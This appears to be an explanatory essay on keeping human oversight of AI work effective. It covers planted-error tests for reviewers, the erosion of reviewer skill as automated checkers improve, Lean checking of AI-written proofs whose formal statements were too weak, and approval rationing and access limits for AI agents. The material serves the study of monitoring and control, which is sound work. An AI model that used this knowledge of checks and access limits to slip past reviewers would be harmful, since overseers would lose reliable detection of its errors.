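*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether companies that build AI could adopt such practices. After about ten hours' reading, its author thought that some would transfer, such as tracking failures and auditing current practice. But AI researchers keep trying new things and may not learn of a flaw for a long time, whereas aircraft carriers, power plants and hospitals repeat roughly the same work and usually find out quickly when they get it wrong. Even deference to expertise is awkward, because the person who knows most about designing an AI system may think too little about how it could go wrong.

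*“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, a follow-up by the same author the next year, raises the concern that changing an organization's culture may take too long. Genesis Health System, the hospital group that reported no serious safety events after nine years, took about eight years to change its culture, and some people expect dangerous AI sooner than that. The author was not sure whether to believe the hospitals' figures, so eight years is only a rough guide.

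A commenter on the follow-up described how staff came to neglect good safety rules at a spouse's workplace, a laboratory that handled the Covid virus. The staff were highly educated and had to take about a month of safety training and pass an exam. Yet they put off replacing filters when their protective suits signalled that they should, and regularly stayed all night without proper sleep. This is a single secondhand account, but it resembles the drift that Vaughan found at NASA.

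Another commenter, Yoav Hollander, helped invent methods for testing computer chips and self-driving cars, and thought those industries were a better model. Their engineers build something new each time, and too many bugs can end a project. Companies often separate the testers from the designers. The testers, who may outnumber the designers, have a strong incentive to find as many important bugs as they can. A self-driving car may at first run only in certain areas and weather, and managers widen those limits as the evidence improves.

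Hollander admitted that his picture was slightly idealised. His comparison answers the objection that research is not repetitive. However, chip testers can check a chip against a detailed specification, and nobody has a complete specification for how an AI agent should behave. A third commenter doubted that companies would do any of this unprompted, and predicted that most strong cultures of risk management have a government regulator behind them.

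The objection about research applies less to people who review an AI's output. They do much the same job hundreds of times a week, as nurses and air traffic controllers do, but they seldom find out which errors they missed. An employer can supply that feedback by planting errors in the output.

### Testing the checker with planted errors

Airports test their X-ray screeners with software that adds the image of a weapon to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener learns almost at once whether they caught it. An employer could likewise add known errors to the AI work that people check, keeping a list so that somebody can remove the errors before the work is used.

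A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer misses. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted errors, or 90%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the reviewer could be missing one error in five or one in 25.

An employer needs about 300 planted errors to show that a reviewer misses fewer than 1% of errors, and the reviewer has to catch them all. Someone who misses exactly 1% will catch all of *n* planted errors with a probability of 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% when *n* is 300, so a reviewer who catches all 300 probably misses fewer than 1%. If the reviewer misses one, the employer needs about 475 planted errors in total to reach the same conclusion.

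At one planted error per 100 items, a test with 300 errors takes 30,000 items, or 1,000 hours of reviewing at two minutes per item. Planting one error per ten items cuts this to 100 hours. But people find common targets more easily than rare ones, so the reviewer will probably do better in the test than in ordinary work. The employer could avoid this by planting errors at the higher rate all the time. That might also keep reviewers alert, since short periods when targets were common were the only remedy that helped in Wolfe's experiments.

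The employer must also record how often the reviewer rejects good work. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to detect errors perfectly, as Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. They add that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. For research written by AI, they suggest planting sign errors, unsuitable statistical tests, and leaks of training data into test data.

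When an employer tests reviewers by planting errors in an AI's work, the errors that are easy to plant are often easy to spot. In Beck's experiment, people caught 82% of errors such as confused digits but only 31% of those that depended on the reporting rules. Suppose confused digits make up 90% of the planted errors but only 30% of the AI's real ones, and the rest depend on the rules. At Beck's rates, reviewers would catch 77% of the errors in the test but only 46% of the real ones.

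The employer can narrow that gap by planting errors that earlier reviewers missed, and by updating the set of planted errors whenever the AI changes. But the employer can't plant kinds of error that nobody has recognised yet.

### Keeping the skill to check

Gan and Gan focus mainly on how reviewers' skill changes over time. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They imagine a company whose staff review software changes with the help of an automated checker. One day the checker stops working, and company policy says that experienced staff will take over. They ask how the company could be sure those staff would still recognise the errors.

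Their model uses the same measure of sensitivity, d′, as the example of the customer replies. Evidence about an error comes from three independent sources, whose contributions add up when d′ is squared:

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

The baseline, set at 0.25, is what people without special training can detect. Suppose the staff's skill adds 2.46 and the checker adds 6.25. Then d′² is 8.96 and d′ is about 3, so the company catches 91% of errors while rejecting 5% of good work. If the checker fails, d′² falls to 2.71 and the company catches 50% of errors at the same rejection rate.

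Gan and Gan simulated three companies that differ only in the quality of their checker. In their model, skill fades unless the company pays for practice and training, which take effect only later. Each company knows this, bears the full cost of every error that gets through, and chooses the mix of practice and training that minimises its total costs.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After five periods | After ten periods |
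|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Nobody in the model is careless, but a company with a good checker spends less on human skill because extra skill prevents few additional errors while the checker is working. In the long run, the company with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the company with the worst. But when the checker is interrupted, the company with the best checker misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the other.

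Gan and Gan chose the inputs to the simulation, so it shows how the effect could arise but not how large it would be in a real company. The result also requires that a better checker make human skill less valuable. Some tools may make skill more valuable, because an expert can do more with what the tool finds.

A company might plan to retrain people when the checker fails. Suppose staff lose 10% of their skill each period and retraining takes four periods to have any effect. A team that starts with exactly the skill it needs will have 73% of it by the fourth period (0.9³ = 0.729). To have enough skill until the retraining takes effect, it must start with about 37% more than it needs (1/0.729 = 1.372).

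Gan and Gan propose that a company that relies on people as a fallback decide what share of errors they must catch without the checker, then work out how much skill that takes. In the simulation, requiring them to catch at least 50% raises costs by about 15% at the company with the best checker and does not raise them at the other two. The company can also reject more work while the checker is unavailable. If staff who have lost the best checker reject 20% of good work instead of 5%, they catch 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

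To maintain the skill of people who review AI work, Gan and Gan suggest borrowing from the rules for American nuclear reactor operators. An operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, or else complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to full duty. Operators also take a test every year. Reviewers could have to do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular tests on cases with known answers, and work under supervision if they fall short.

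Somebody also has to check whether the practice happens. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but government auditors reported in 2016 that the agency was poorly equipped to find out how often pilots did so.

Practice can preserve a skill only if people already have it. Gan and Gan acknowledge that their framework does not protect against errors that people can't evaluate, and practice would not enable one physicist to check all 50 of GPT-6 Astra's answers. The company also has to know when its checker has failed. Most doctors in the heart-sound trial did not notice the AI getting worse, which is a good reason to follow Gan and Gan's suggestion to regularly test the checker on new cases.

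### Letting software check the steps

When an AI is better at a task than the people checking its work, they may still be able to answer a smaller question about that work. Mathematicians have taken this approach furthest. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a program called the kernel can verify every step. People then have to check only that the proof proves the right theorem.

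Checking proofs by computer can save an enormous amount of reading. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof was about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), AI agents working under human direction produced the new proof, about 43.1 million lines, in 24 days. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take one person about 60 working years.

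Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, reports that the definitions that determine what the theorem means take up about 5,600 lines. Going through them at the same pace would take two working days. Yet the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, an important part of the list.

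A small slip in a statement can change its meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because zero is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this slip because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept a proof of it.

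A related problem arose with hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that the proof was "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

An expert committee found a weak statement in OpenAI's 2026 proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists mathematically. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Lausson (2026) reports in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the prose version of the proof runs to 1,147 pages. The five committee members focused on the Lean version. Douglas and colleagues explained in early November that they were checking whether its definitions and problem statements matched the ones physicists and mathematicians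 normally use.

Later that month, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the proof passed them. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, which Lean could not have detected.

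This approach let the committee's five specialists assess a proof that would have taken far longer to check line by line, but they still needed weeks and a deep knowledge of the subject. Few people could have written those stronger tests.

The checking software can have faults too, as Lean's kernel did in 2026. A second program written by different people can guard against this. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026, and *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reported that two independently written kernels had accepted the full proof. The programs don't tire or defer to each other, as two nurses checking each other's work can, but the people who wrote them could have misunderstood the same rule.

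All of this requires an exact statement of what counts as correct. Programmers can sometimes write one, but it may be too weak, like OpenAI's first theorem. If they only require a sorting program to return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. For a letter to a customer or a decision about a benefit, nobody can write a complete statement of this kind, so people still have to judge the work itself.

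### Asking authors to explain their work

Organisations can also ask more of the people who submit AI-assisted work. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted for 2027 to come with a video of an author explaining it. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee argued that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

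An author who has to explain a proof on video has a reason to study it first, and may notice a gap that would have taken a reviewer days to find. But an author can explain a wrong proof fluently or read out a script that an AI wrote, and a reviewer watching a recording can't ask questions. A short live interview would be a harder test, but it would take more of the reviewers' time. The STOC rules are experimental, and it is too early to tell whether the videos improve reviewing.

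STOC also limits each author to five papers. ICLR, a large AI conference, has set a limit for 2027 of 20 papers per author, or one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field. Gan and Gan report that ICLR submissions rose by about 60% between 2024 and 2025, while the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make decisions, rose by 32%. Limits give reviewers more time for each paper, but a newcomer with two good papers can submit only one.

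### Fewer approvals, and limits that need no vigilance

A company can ration approvals in a similar way. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a scheme for AI agents in drug development, based partly on interviews with 18 experts. Companies would supervise an agent more closely if it does more by itself, if its actions are hard to undo or trace, or if its mistakes could harm patients. Burugupalli and colleagues also treat human review as a safeguard that the company has to test.

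Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and two of the requests are dangerous. The company decides to require a programmer's approval only for the 20 actions that would be hard to undo, which include both dangerous ones. One request in ten is now dangerous instead of one in 100, so the programmer is more likely to stay alert. Spending five minutes on each of the 20 takes 100 minutes, half as long as spending one minute on each of the 200. The programmer should also have less approval fatigue.

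But somebody has to choose those 20 actions, and a dangerous action that isn't among them gets no human check. Harm can also come from a series of steps that each look reasonable. Burugupalli and colleagues describe an agent that chooses hospitals for a clinical trial. It reads the trial's requirements correctly and retrieves the right records of past enrolment, but leaves out the hospitals' current capacity, so its ranking is misleading. A person who approved each step separately might never notice the omission.

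The company can remove the need for some approvals by restricting what the agent can do. Incompatible fittings stop an anaesthetist from connecting the wrong hose. Similarly, a programmer can give the agent a copy of the customer database and no password for the real one. The agent could then delete every record in the copy without affecting a customer, even if nobody was watching. Automatic backups also help, because they make deletions easier to undo.

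Such limits fail if the agent can reach more than its designers realise. An agent that works on a copy of the database is still dangerous if somebody has left the password to the real database in a file it can read. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore assess what an agent could do through its tools, passwords and network connections if a safeguard failed. Engineers can search for such passwords before the agent starts work, when they have time to be thorough.

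Limits are less effective when an agent needs the same power to do its job that it could use to cause harm. An agent that pays refunds must have access to money, and no simple rule can identify every undeserved claim. But a company can cap each automatic refund at £100 and the daily total at £5,000, which limits how much it can lose in a day and lets its staff spend their time on larger claims.
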